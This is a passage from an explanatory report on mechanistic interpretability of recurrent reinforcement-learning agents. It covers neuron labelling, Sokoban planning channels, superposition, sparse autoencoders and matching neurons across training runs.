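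*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) uses such approximations to split an LSTM's output into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part that involves everything else. It treats the gates as the place where inputs interact. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on this method, calls the result "necessarily approximate" because the method has to replace σ and tanh with linear approximations before it can separate the summed inputs.

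A researcher can also freeze the gates at their recorded values, which leaves a plain sum inside the candidate but misses any input that works by opening a gate. Either way, the trace produces a hypothesis, and the researcher can check how good the approximation was by removing the supposed driver, running the network again and comparing the real change with the predicted one.

Another approach, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes as common, is to find fixed points, states in which the whole memory would stay the same, and approximate the network's behaviour near them with linear equations. This approach doesn't examine individual weights. It is useful for studying how a memory holds a value, but it reveals little about any one neuron.

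### Outgoing weights that confirm a label

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) shows how outgoing weights can support a neuron's label. It examines how an LSTM picks the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the model has to remember that "boy" is singular while it reads "cars".

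They set each of the model's 1,300 LSTM neurons to zero in turn, and two stood out. Without neuron 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and the verb fell from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Without neuron 776, accuracy on the reverse case fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. Each neuron mattered for only one type of subject, so they called 988 the singular neuron and 776 the plural neuron.

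The neurons' weights to the output layer gave an independent check on their labels. The singular neuron's cell state is strongly negative after a singular subject. If its label is right, its weights to singular verbs should also be negative, because a negative activation times a negative weight makes those verbs more likely. Lakretz and colleagues found this pattern for both neurons, whose weights clearly separated singular from plural verbs. Two arbitrary neurons showed no such separation.

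But ten other neurons with similarly separated weights followed only the most recent noun, so they would switch to plural on "the boy near the cars." Outgoing weights can therefore show how a neuron's signal affects the output but not how long the neuron holds it, so the researcher also needs the recordings and the gates. In the same model, a neuron that follows sentence structure has strong connections to the two number neurons, which suggests how the network controls when to keep the subject's number.

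### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

The most complete tracing in a reinforcement learning agent comes from networks that play Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agents see the whole board, and their training is "model-free", without a simulator of the game to plan with. Their memory has three LSTM-like layers, which the network runs through three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, with one neuron per channel for every square of the board.

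Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. For each square, they probed for the direction of the next push from it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe takes only the 32 numbers at one square as input and has 160 parameters, so it can't compute a route across the board by itself.

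The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets, often with a gap or a mistake. In the examples the team shows, several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route that turns out to be blocked is replaced by another. The team presents this as a qualitative finding.

They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its memory. The probes' scores rose over these passes. Because the probes were scored against what the agent went on to do, the rise shows that it was settling on a plan, whether good or bad. Taufeeque and colleagues provide better evidence that extra passes improve the plan. Their agent, which had the same design, solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels normally and 81.3 per cent after standing still for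 six steps.

Bush and colleagues could also redirect their agent with these probes, but their method doesn't explain how the network extends a route by another square, or how it drops one.

### Channels that hold a path

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they didn't need probes. They looked through all 96 channels of their network and could describe most of them directly:

| Group | Channels | What a strongly active neuron at a square means |
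|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes a box or the agent |
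| No label | 21 | Unclear |

(The sign varies. In some channels a strongly negative activation carries the message.)

They call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. To test the grouping, they removed what a channel had stored by erasing its value from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

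In a second test, they edited the channels to make the agent take a different action and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe's directions. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They say the agent-movement scores were low because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. They argue that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

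### Weights that extend and choose plans

Since each channel has a clear meaning, the weights between channels can be interpreted too. A 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a kernel, connects one channel to another, and the network uses the same kernel at every square. A neuron's sum therefore has nine contributions from each input channel, one for each square in its neighbourhood.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 6. The kernels from the board image to the "push right" channel activate that channel near the box and the target. One set of kernels between path channels then extends the path forwards, so activity on square 1 raises activity on square 2, then square 3. Another set extends it backwards from square 5 to square 4, and the two halves meet. Kernels that connect channels for different directions add turns, but their weights are smaller, so paths mostly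 run straight until something stops them.

Walls and targets contribute negative values that keep a path from running through them. The kernels that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, so a path that leads into a wall fades square by square until another can replace it. The team tested this on 512 levels by turning the negative values positive. In the channels that hold moves far ahead, this kept the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases. In the channels for moves coming soon, it did so in only 48.9 per cent, perhaps because negative values there also serve other purposes.

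Choosing between two good paths depends on negative weights between channels for different directions at the same square. An invented example shows how a small lead grows. Let "down" start at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, and let each channel's next value be 1.4 times its own value minus 0.6 times the other's:

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
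| 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −0.21 |

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and set the weights between the "down" and "right" box channels in the real network to zero. Both routes then stayed active. This is a stronger test than clamping a neuron because it removes one specific connection and leaves the neurons' other inputs unchanged.

The trace continues to the action. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, and one agent-movement channel copies a box-movement channel shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current position and spread it over the whole board, and the last layers read the action from there. Editing these final channels changed the action in about 99 per cent of cases.

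The weights also explained why the network's paths faded before they connected on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on. It could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15. When the team multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, the network solved the level at sizes up to 25 × 25. With larger factors, the plan could get stuck in a loop.

This clarity depends partly on the agent's design. When the team replaced parts of the memory with their average values, performance fell by 2.7 per cent for the forget gate and 21.3 per cent for the old cell state. Averaging any other gate or the outputs left the network unable to solve a single level. Based on the first two results, the team dropped two terms from the sum and concentrated on the kernels. A Sokoban agent can presumably manage with a short memory because the board is always in view and it can rebuild a lost plan. The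 DeepMind agent never sees the order of the goals in GoalCycle3D, so the same simplification would probably fail there.

### What the Sokoban trace leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. It doesn't explain how the agent decides to push one box part of the way, switch to another and come back. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Individual kernels are less regular than the averages, and many differ from the idealised pattern by a shift or an extra square. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may do things that nobody thought to look for.

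### Holding a future move

The path channels encode goals in a sense that neuron 123 in the DeepMind agent doesn't appear to. Neuron 123 is active while the agent is inside a sphere and settles around zero between visits, so its activity reflects the present, or at most the next moment. A neuron in a box-movement channel is active at a square where no box has arrived yet, and it encodes something the agent is going to do.

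One can check which kind a neuron is by trying to predict its activation. A regression on the visible board predicted the activations of the box-movement channels with an average correlation of only 0.21. Adding the agent's future moves raised this to 0.66. For the channels that mostly mark targets, the visible board alone gave 0.71, and adding future moves raised this only to 0.77.

Some channels store a later move. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push, which moves to a short-term channel once the first push is over. If the first push is right and the second is down, the "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first box has moved right.

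It's less clear that the path channels also represent how good a plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. But their own experiment shows that the plan only loosely follows the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes score higher. When they started the network with two half-built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer route had three squares left, it chose the shorter one. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest. So the evidence for a stored plan is strong, but the evidence for a stored objective depends on how broadly one defines "objective".

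In GoalCycle3D, a neuron of this second kind would be active from the moment the agent leaves red until it reaches blue, and would encode that blue is next. Clamping it while the agent runs should send the agent to blue. Nobody has reported such a neuron in the DeepMind agent, and the agent's plan may well be spread over many neurons.

### What to trace in the DeepMind agent

Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't trace the weights into or out of either neuron, though doing so would be manageable. The LSTM receives 256 numbers from the encoder and 512 from the previous step's belief state. Including a bias term, each neuron has 769 weights for the candidate value and for each of the three gates, or 3,076 incoming weights in total.

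The first obstacle is that the 256 encoder outputs have no labels. The Sokoban network's encoder is linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its layers together to see which objects on the board drive a channel. This method doesn't work for the encoder in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, which contains several nonlinear steps. A researcher could instead feed it pairs of observations identical except for the avatar markers, see which outputs change, and multiply each change by its weight into the social neuron.

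Here is what I would expect different readings of the two neurons to predict:

| Reading | Largest contributions in | Where the signal should go |
|---|---|---|
| Social neuron is an avatar detector with some memory | Encoder outputs that change with the avatar markers, and its own past value | Anywhere |
| Social neuron tracks whether the expert is still around | The same, plus memory of where the obstacles are | Policy head, or neurons that store the route |
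| Social neuron only serves the attention loss | Any of these | Mostly the prediction head |
| Goal neuron marks being inside a sphere | Encoder outputs that change with the goal readings | Anywhere |
| Goal neuron responds to the last reward | Encoder outputs that change with the reward input | Value head, or neurons that store the route |
| Goal neuron anticipates reward | Neurons that remember the order of the spheres | Policy and value heads |

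A neuron can affect the agent's behavior indirectly through the memory as well as directly through the heads. For example, a goal neuron that marks arrival could help the agent by opening the input gates of the neurons that store which sphere comes next. That connection would appear in the recurrent weights, not in the heads.

The second obstacle is that the DeepMind memory is dense, with every neuron connected to every other, and single weights in dense networks seldom have a role that a person can describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights from four language models one at a time, had another AI model write a rule for when each weight mattered, and checked the rules on new text. About 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in two models whose training had forced most weights to zero,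 compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent of the weights in two ordinary dense models.

For the DeepMind agent, adding up contributions over groups of neurons, such as all the encoder outputs that respond to an avatar, therefore makes more sense than interpreting weights one at a time. Setting one group's weights into the social neuron to zero while the agent acts would then test the trace, as cutting the connections between "down" and "right" did in Sokoban.

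## Measuring what is spread across many neurons

The weights in the DeepMind agent connect every neuron in the memory to every other, so the network can spread one fact across many neurons or mix several facts in the same one. Searching the neurons one at a time may therefore give a poor description of the memory, even if every correlation found is real.

### Two facts in two neurons

Imagine a memory of two neurons that has to hold two facts. Let p be 1 when the expert is present and 0 when it is absent, and let g be 1 when the agent is inside a sphere and 0 when it is outside. The network stores them as

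h₁ = (p + g) / √2

h₂ = (p − g) / √2

| Expert | Agent | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Outside | 0 | 0 |
| Present | Outside | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Absent | Inside a sphere | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Present | Inside a sphere | 1.41 | 0 |

If the four situations are equally common, either neuron alone can predict whether the expert is present with at most 75 per cent accuracy. But (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals p and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 equals g, so a linear probe on both neurons can recover both facts perfectly.

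How mixed the two neurons' responses appear also depends on how often each state occurs in the recordings. If the expert is present half the time and the agent spends a tenth of its time inside spheres, either neuron alone predicts the expert's presence with 95 per cent accuracy. A search would then identify both as social neurons and miss that they also respond to goals.

Both of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, offers superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network stores more facts than it has neurons by giving each fact its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

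Three facts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a fact, the next layer takes the dot product of the state and that fact's direction and treats a negative result as zero. When only A is true, the state is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both true, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are weaker but still usable. When all three are true, the state is (0, 0), the same as when none are true. Superposition therefore works best for facts that are rarely true together.

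The memory that holds p and g has as many neurons as facts, so its neurons are polysemantic without superposition. The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which a network encodes a fact nonlinearly or builds its representation from parts that do not correspond to separate features. A linear probe can separate p and g exactly, whereas features in superposition interfere with one another. The expert's presence is a poor candidate for superposition because it is true for much of an episode and would interfere with other facts during that time.

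### Why single neurons have some special standing

If a network only multiplied by weights and added, the choice of neurons would be arbitrary. We could replace p and g with the two mixtures and change the next layer's weights to unmix them, and the network would behave the same. Real networks also apply functions to each neuron separately, which removes this freedom. An LSTM gives each slot of the cell state its own gates and applies tanh to each slot separately.

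Forget gates favour keeping facts with different lifetimes in different slots. Suppose the agent has to forget that it was inside a sphere (g) but remember that the expert is present (p). If p and g are in separate slots, a forget gate of 1 for p and 0 for g is enough. If the slots hold the mixtures and both facts are true, the slot for (p − g)/√2 contains 0 and has to become 0.71. A forget gate can't make this change because it only multiplies the stored value.

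This guarantees nothing, for several reasons. The network can add the missing 0.71 through the input gate. Facts that it needs for the same length of time can share slots without any disadvantage. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero (tanh 0.15 is 0.149), so it hardly constrains a neuron that moves between 0 and 0.15, as the published social neuron does. Finally, the heads read the belief state through ordinary weights, which can pick out a direction as easily as they can pick out a single neuron.

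So whether a single number means anything depends on where in a network it comes from. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) states that no single coordinate of a robot control model's layer outputs has a meaning a human can name, and attributes this to superposition. Those outputs are the model's running state, which layers mostly add to. The neurons that Häon and colleagues labelled "fast" and "slow" are inside the layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

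### Three measurements

Several tests measure how widely a fact is spread across the neurons in the agent's memory. Sparse probing gives the accuracy of the best probe that uses at most k neurons. Training a new probe without the chosen neuron shows how much information about the fact the other neurons carry. Comparing the chosen neuron with random directions shows whether it predicts the fact better than an arbitrary combination of neurons.

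The table applies the neuron-based measurements to three hypothetical memories. In each, the expert is present half the time. "Noise" is the standard deviation of a neuron's activation around its usual level.

| Memory | Best single neuron | Best 16 neurons | New probe without the best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron shifts by 0.15 when the expert leaves, with noise of 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 50% |
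| 64 neurons are exact copies of that neuron | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 64 neurons each shift by 0.15, with independent noise of 0.15 | 69% | 98% | Over 99% |

If the noise is normally distributed, the accuracy of k equally informative neurons is Φ( √k × shift / (2 × noise) ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For 16 neurons in the last row, this gives Φ(2), or 98 per cent.

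Only the last column distinguishes the memory with a single social neuron from the one with 64 copies. This test requires training a new probe after removing the best neuron, because the old probe would still rely on it. Repeatedly removing the best remaining neuron and retraining shows how many neurons must be removed before accuracy falls to chance.

A random direction for comparison gives each of the 512 neurons a random weight, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1. Each weight is then around 1/√512 = 0.044 in size. If one neuron shifts by 0.15 and all the others vary by 0.2 for unrelated reasons, a random direction shifts by about 0.007 against noise of 0.2, which is too small to be useful. But if all 512 neurons shift by 0.15, some up and some down, with independent noise of 0.15, a typical random direction shifts about as much as a single neuron and is just as noisy. The top-ranked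 neuron would then have no special role.

### What the 90 per cent figure allows

DeepMind's social neurons receive over 90 per cent of the probe's attention, and they alone were enough to predict the expert's presence. Both findings fit either a memory with one social neuron or a memory with 64 copies of it. Because copies are interchangeable, which ones get the weight depends on chance during training, so concentrated weight does not show that the information is concentrated. If the social group is close to its upper limit of 19 neurons, its accuracy would not even rule out the memory of 64 noisy neurons.

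The preprint does not describe retraining a probe without the social neurons, although the existing recordings would be enough to do this. Such a probe would probably do well, because the attention loss trained the memory to hold the expert's position.

The agent also has to remember more than whether the expert is present. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent's memory neurons encode "a subset of the sufficient statistics", which are the facts about the past that an agent needs to act well. Those facts also include the order of the spheres, and nobody has reported where the agent stores it.

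### Selective neurons and important neurons

A sharp response to one thing suggests that a neuron matters. In 2018, a team at DeepMind tested this in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each neuron's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class of image, and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. The team then set one neuron at a time to zero, or one whole channel in networks with channels, and measured how much worse the network performed.

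In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Batch normalisation, a standard training technique, made neurons less selective but increased the information they carried about the class. Both are possible because a neuron can be slightly informative about many classes at once.

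Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for whole classes, and that simpler features might behave differently. Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead, because if several neurons carry the same information, removing one does little damage, however important the information is.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes follow-up studies that disagreed. One team got the same result when it removed neurons one at a time, but when it removed many together, the results suggested that selective neurons help. Another found that removing a selective neuron made the network worse at some classes and better at others, so overall accuracy barely changed.

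Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead of the finished network. They added average selectivity to the training objective, with a weight that could reward or penalise it. In a 20-layer network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. In an 18-layer network trained on a harder set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from neurons to other directions, and found that it had reduced selectivity in general.

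These results show that a classifier can do without selective neurons, but not that such neurons are unused when they do occur. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does the most harm early in training. An LSTM that must remember a fact for many steps may depend on single neurons more than an image classifier does. For example, Lakretz and colleagues' language model lost much of its accuracy on one kind of sentence when they removed a single neuron.

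The experiment would transfer well to GoalCycle3D. During training, one could penalise any single neuron for separating "expert present" from "expert absent". If the agent still reached a CT of 0.85, a social neuron would be only one of several ways to store whether an expert is present.

### How concentrated agents' memories are

Agents trained by reinforcement learning vary widely in how many neurons they use. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari games with their image-processing layers frozen at random weights. On Pong, these agents used only 1 to 3 of the 64 neurons in the next layer, or 5 to 11 in a version of the game with some randomness. Agents with trainable image layers used 55 to 64. The agents with frozen layers used more neurons on harder games, 19 to 26 on Breakout and about 42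 on Space Invaders. Among three Pong agents trained the same way, the one with 5 active neurons levelled off at 14 points, while those with 7 and 11 reached over 18.

When Norton removed the active neurons, the agents played no better than random ones. This was almost certain to happen, because the inactive neurons had no signal to pass on. The contrast between the frozen and trainable versions is more informative, because the same game produced a concentrated code in one and a spread-out code in the other.

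Neurons in animal brains often respond to several signals at once. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained mice to steer an object into a reward zone with a joystick and recorded neurons across six regions of the cortex. About 48 per cent of the neurons responded to at least one feature of the task, and 74 per cent of those responded to a combination of features, such as the object's position and speed.

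The team also trained agents with 1,620 different settings on the same task. It counted the neurons whose activity followed the expected reward at each position and those whose activity followed the agent's choice of action. Agents did well only when they had many of both kinds. This is a correlation, so good performance may as easily produce such neurons as result from them. The count describes a population and does not single out any neuron.

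### Shared activity in mice and agents

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Nature, 2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues studied pairs of interacting mice and pairs of interacting AI agents to find which part of one network's activity varies with its partner's.

They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour, while two mice interacted freely. They compared glutamatergic neurons, which excite other cells and make up most of the cortex, with GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other cells. Forty-five per cent of the GABAergic neurons responded to social behaviour, compared with 10 per cent of the glutamatergic neurons.

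To find shared activity, the team computed the covariance between every neuron in one mouse and every neuron in the other. It then looked for a direction in each brain, meaning a weighting of its neurons, that made the two weighted sums covary as strongly as possible. Further pairs of directions were found at right angles to the earlier ones. Suppose each animal had two neurons and every cross-animal pair had a covariance of 0.4. Weighting both neurons in each animal by 1/√2 gives two signals with a covariance of 4 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, twice that of any single pair. The team kept the directions whose correlation was higher than expected by chance. About 30 per cent of the variance in GABAergic neurons was shared in this way, against about 5 per cent in glutamatergic ones. When a divider separated the mice, no directions met this test.

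Each AI agent had a recurrent memory of 256 neurons and saw only part of its surroundings. An explorer earned reward for reaching new tiles, and a chaser also earned reward for colliding with the explorer. In a non-social control, the agents earned reward only for tiles and could not see each other. Only the social agents learned to interact, and classifiers could decode collisions and the partner's movements from their memories. The social agents also had far more shared directions. The control agents had almost none even when they could see what the social agents saw, so a common view of the arena does not explain the sharing.

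Then came the intervention. Before the chaser computed each action, the team removed the ten strongest shared directions from its memory:

h′ = h − (u₁·h) u₁ − (u₂·h) u₂ − … − (u₁₀·h) u₁₀

Each u is a direction of length 1, and u·h is the activity along it. Removing the activity along these directions made the chaser collide with the explorer less often, keep it in view for less of the time and stay further away. Removing a similar amount of variance in random directions caused no significant drop in performance. DeepMind's social neuron was not tested with this kind of control, which was applied here while the agent was acting.

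The result shows that the chaser uses these directions. It gives less support to the idea that the *matching* between the two networks matters. The shared directions carry information about the explorer's behaviour, so removing them deprives the chaser of some of that information, which would hurt its performance even if the explorer had no network. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* goes further than the experiment when it says that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions". Removing the same ten directions while the trained chaser pursues an explorer that follows a script would test the claim. If the chaser's performance dropped by the same amount, synchrony would not explain the drop.

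The comparison between species has limits too. Zhang, Phi and colleagues could not remove shared activity from the mice, and they say the mouse cell types have no direct counterpart in the artificial networks. We therefore can't use the 45 per cent figure to estimate how many of the DeepMind agent's 512 neurons should be social. The mouse figures also count every neuron with a detectable response, while DeepMind's threshold allows at most 19 social neurons, or 3.7 per cent, so its search could not have found a widely spread signal even if there was one.

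### Sparse autoencoders on policies

Shared directions and probes both need something to compare the memory with, either a label or a second network. A sparse autoencoder needs only the recorded activations h. It has two parts:

a = f( W_enc h + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, a, the activations of the autoencoder's features. The function f sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds h from a, with each feature contributing its own fixed direction. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt state ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the numbers in a, so that most activations are zero at any moment. In the case of three facts in two neurons, an ideal sparse autoencoder would recover the three directions from the recorded states alone. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the method as a set of linear probes without known labels.

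Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, and in 2025 and 2026 they applied them to agents. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for signs of success and failure in a robot control model. It trains an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 runs and keeps only the 64 strongest features at each step, about 3 per cent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play a game and adds a term to the training objective:

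loss = |ĥ − h|² + β × (sum of the features) + 0.1 × |G(a) − ℓ|²

The last term trains a linear layer, G, to predict the agent's action scores, ℓ, from the features, which encourages features that matter for behaviour. Because the features are trained to predict the agent's actions, a later finding that they do so is weak evidence.

A feature that tracks something in the scene may have no effect on what the agent does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to a model's input from features that affect its output, and argues that earlier attempts at steering gave poor results because they did not choose features by their effect. Robots output movements rather than readable words, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) stresses that a feature's effect must be tested by how the robot behaves over a whole run.

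Other objections concern the features themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same language model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and simpler methods usually did as well on practical tasks such as lie detection. *Steering LLMs?* reports, by contrast, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, but that their features may not form a complete list. An untrained network should serve as a control here too, because random weights can preserve sparse structure already in the input.

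A sparse autoencoder's training objective is a problem for the DeepMind agent because it puts little weight on neurons with low variance. The social neuron's two levels give it a variance of only about 0.006. If the 512 neurons have an average variance of 0.04, the total is about 20, so an autoencoder that ignored the social neuron would lose only 0.03 per cent of the variance. Ranking by variance has the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is therefore best kept for finding facts that nobody has thought to label.

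### How much of a network anyone can explain

The case against interpreting single neurons came largely from language models. In an early test, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons in GPT-2. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. He attributes the apparent muddle in earlier models mostly to fixable problems, not superposition.

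Mowshowitz calls this an important update but warns that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* adds that Cammarata may be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows. If Cammarata is right about language models, researchers trusted single neurons too little between 2022 and 2025. But an LSTM trained on one family of tasks is a different kind of network, and only measurements of that network can show how its memory works.

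Senior interpretability researchers have doubted that a full explanation is possible. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". It also notes that Cammarata was once pessimistic about the field's progress.

### Agents with built-in concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for a fact, a designer can decide in advance where the fact will go. A concept bottleneck model first computes a short list of concepts that people have specified, then computes its output from those concepts alone. For an agent with memory state h, the value of an action is

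Q = f( g(h) )

where g turns the memory into concepts and f turns the concepts into action values. In GoalCycle3D, one neuron in the bottleneck could be trained to equal 1 when the expert is present, another to equal 1 inside a sphere, and others to mark the next sphere. A researcher could then correct or clamp a concept without first having to find it. The attention loss goes part of the way, since it makes the memory hold the expert's position, but it does not determine which neurons hold it, and the policy can read everything else in the memory too.

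The main weakness is leakage, in which a neuron encodes information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the "expert present" neuron takes the value 0.93 when the expert is on the agent's left and 0.97 when it is on the right. Anyone reading the neuron sees "present" both times, but the policy can use the difference to choose which way to turn. Rounding the value to 0 or 1 removes the extra information, but the agent then has only the listed concepts to work with and will perform badly if the list omits something it needs.

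Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, avoid having to write the list. Their cooperating agents learn their own concepts, and each concept is a blend of two vectors, one for its presence and one for its absence:

c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept applies. The agents also have to rebuild their observations from the concepts, which ties the concepts to what the agents sense. They performed competitively in several cooperative games, including StarCraft battles. But nobody chose the concepts' meanings in advance, so a researcher has to infer them from recordings, with the same risk of mistakes as when interpreting a neuron. Each concept is also a whole vector that can vary with the agent's memory, so a lot of information could leak through it.

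## Repeating the search across training runs, stages and tasks

Neuron 123, the goal neuron, comes from one trained agent. The agent's training started from random weights, so a run with a different seed would have produced a different network. That network might contain a similar neuron at another index, spread the same information over dozens of neurons, or not encode it at all. One run isn't enough to tell whether agents trained in GoalCycle3D reliably develop such a neuron or whether this one did by chance.

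### Why the numbering does not carry over

The order of the neurons in an LSTM is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 12 and 123, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change how the agent acts. The 512 neurons have 512! possible orders, and each new seed produces one of them at random.

The sign of a neuron's activation is also arbitrary. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the agent behaves the same if we reverse the sign of every term that feeds a neuron's candidate value and of every weight applied to the neuron's output. When the expert leaves, a social neuron's activation may therefore rise in one run and fall in another.

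### Matching neurons by their responses

To find the counterpart of neuron 123 in a second agent, a researcher looks for the neuron that responds most similarly to the same input. Agents acting on their own see different things, so the researcher records one agent's observations and feeds them to both networks. The absolute correlation between two neurons' activations over the same timesteps measures how similar the neurons are. It is best to repeat this with the second agent's observations, because a network's memory may behave oddly on a path its own agent did not choose.

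Two memories of 512 neurons give 262,144 correlations. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| | Neuron B7 | Neuron B8 | Neuron B9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Neuron A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If the researcher always takes the strongest remaining pair, A1 goes with B7, A3 with B8 and A2 with B9, and the correlations add up to 1.35. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which here is A1 with B8, A2 with B7 and A3 with B9, for a total of 1.98. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses the algorithm with absolute correlations to compare features of independently trained multimodal language models.

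The algorithm gives every neuron a partner, even A3, which resembles no neuron in the second agent. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair of neurons only if each is the other's nearest match, and calls these "Rosetta Neurons". Only A1 and B7 pass this test. A2 fails despite its correlation of 0.88 with B7, because B7 correlates slightly more strongly with A1. Accepting each neuron's two nearest matches would include A2, but it would also include A3 and B8, whose correlation is 0.30. A search for one neuron's counterpart should therefore report the runners-up and the size of each correlation.

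*Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches learned features across three seeds in two ways, by the direction each feature contributes and by its "footprint", a list of its average activation on each of 50,000 images. Both gave the same ranking of the methods being compared. Directions are comparable there because they all belong to the same image model. Two separately trained agents have no shared set of directions, so only their neurons' responses can be compared. A footprint of one average per episode would be too coarse for GoalCycle3D, because a social neuron would have the same average in every episode if the expert were present for half of each one.

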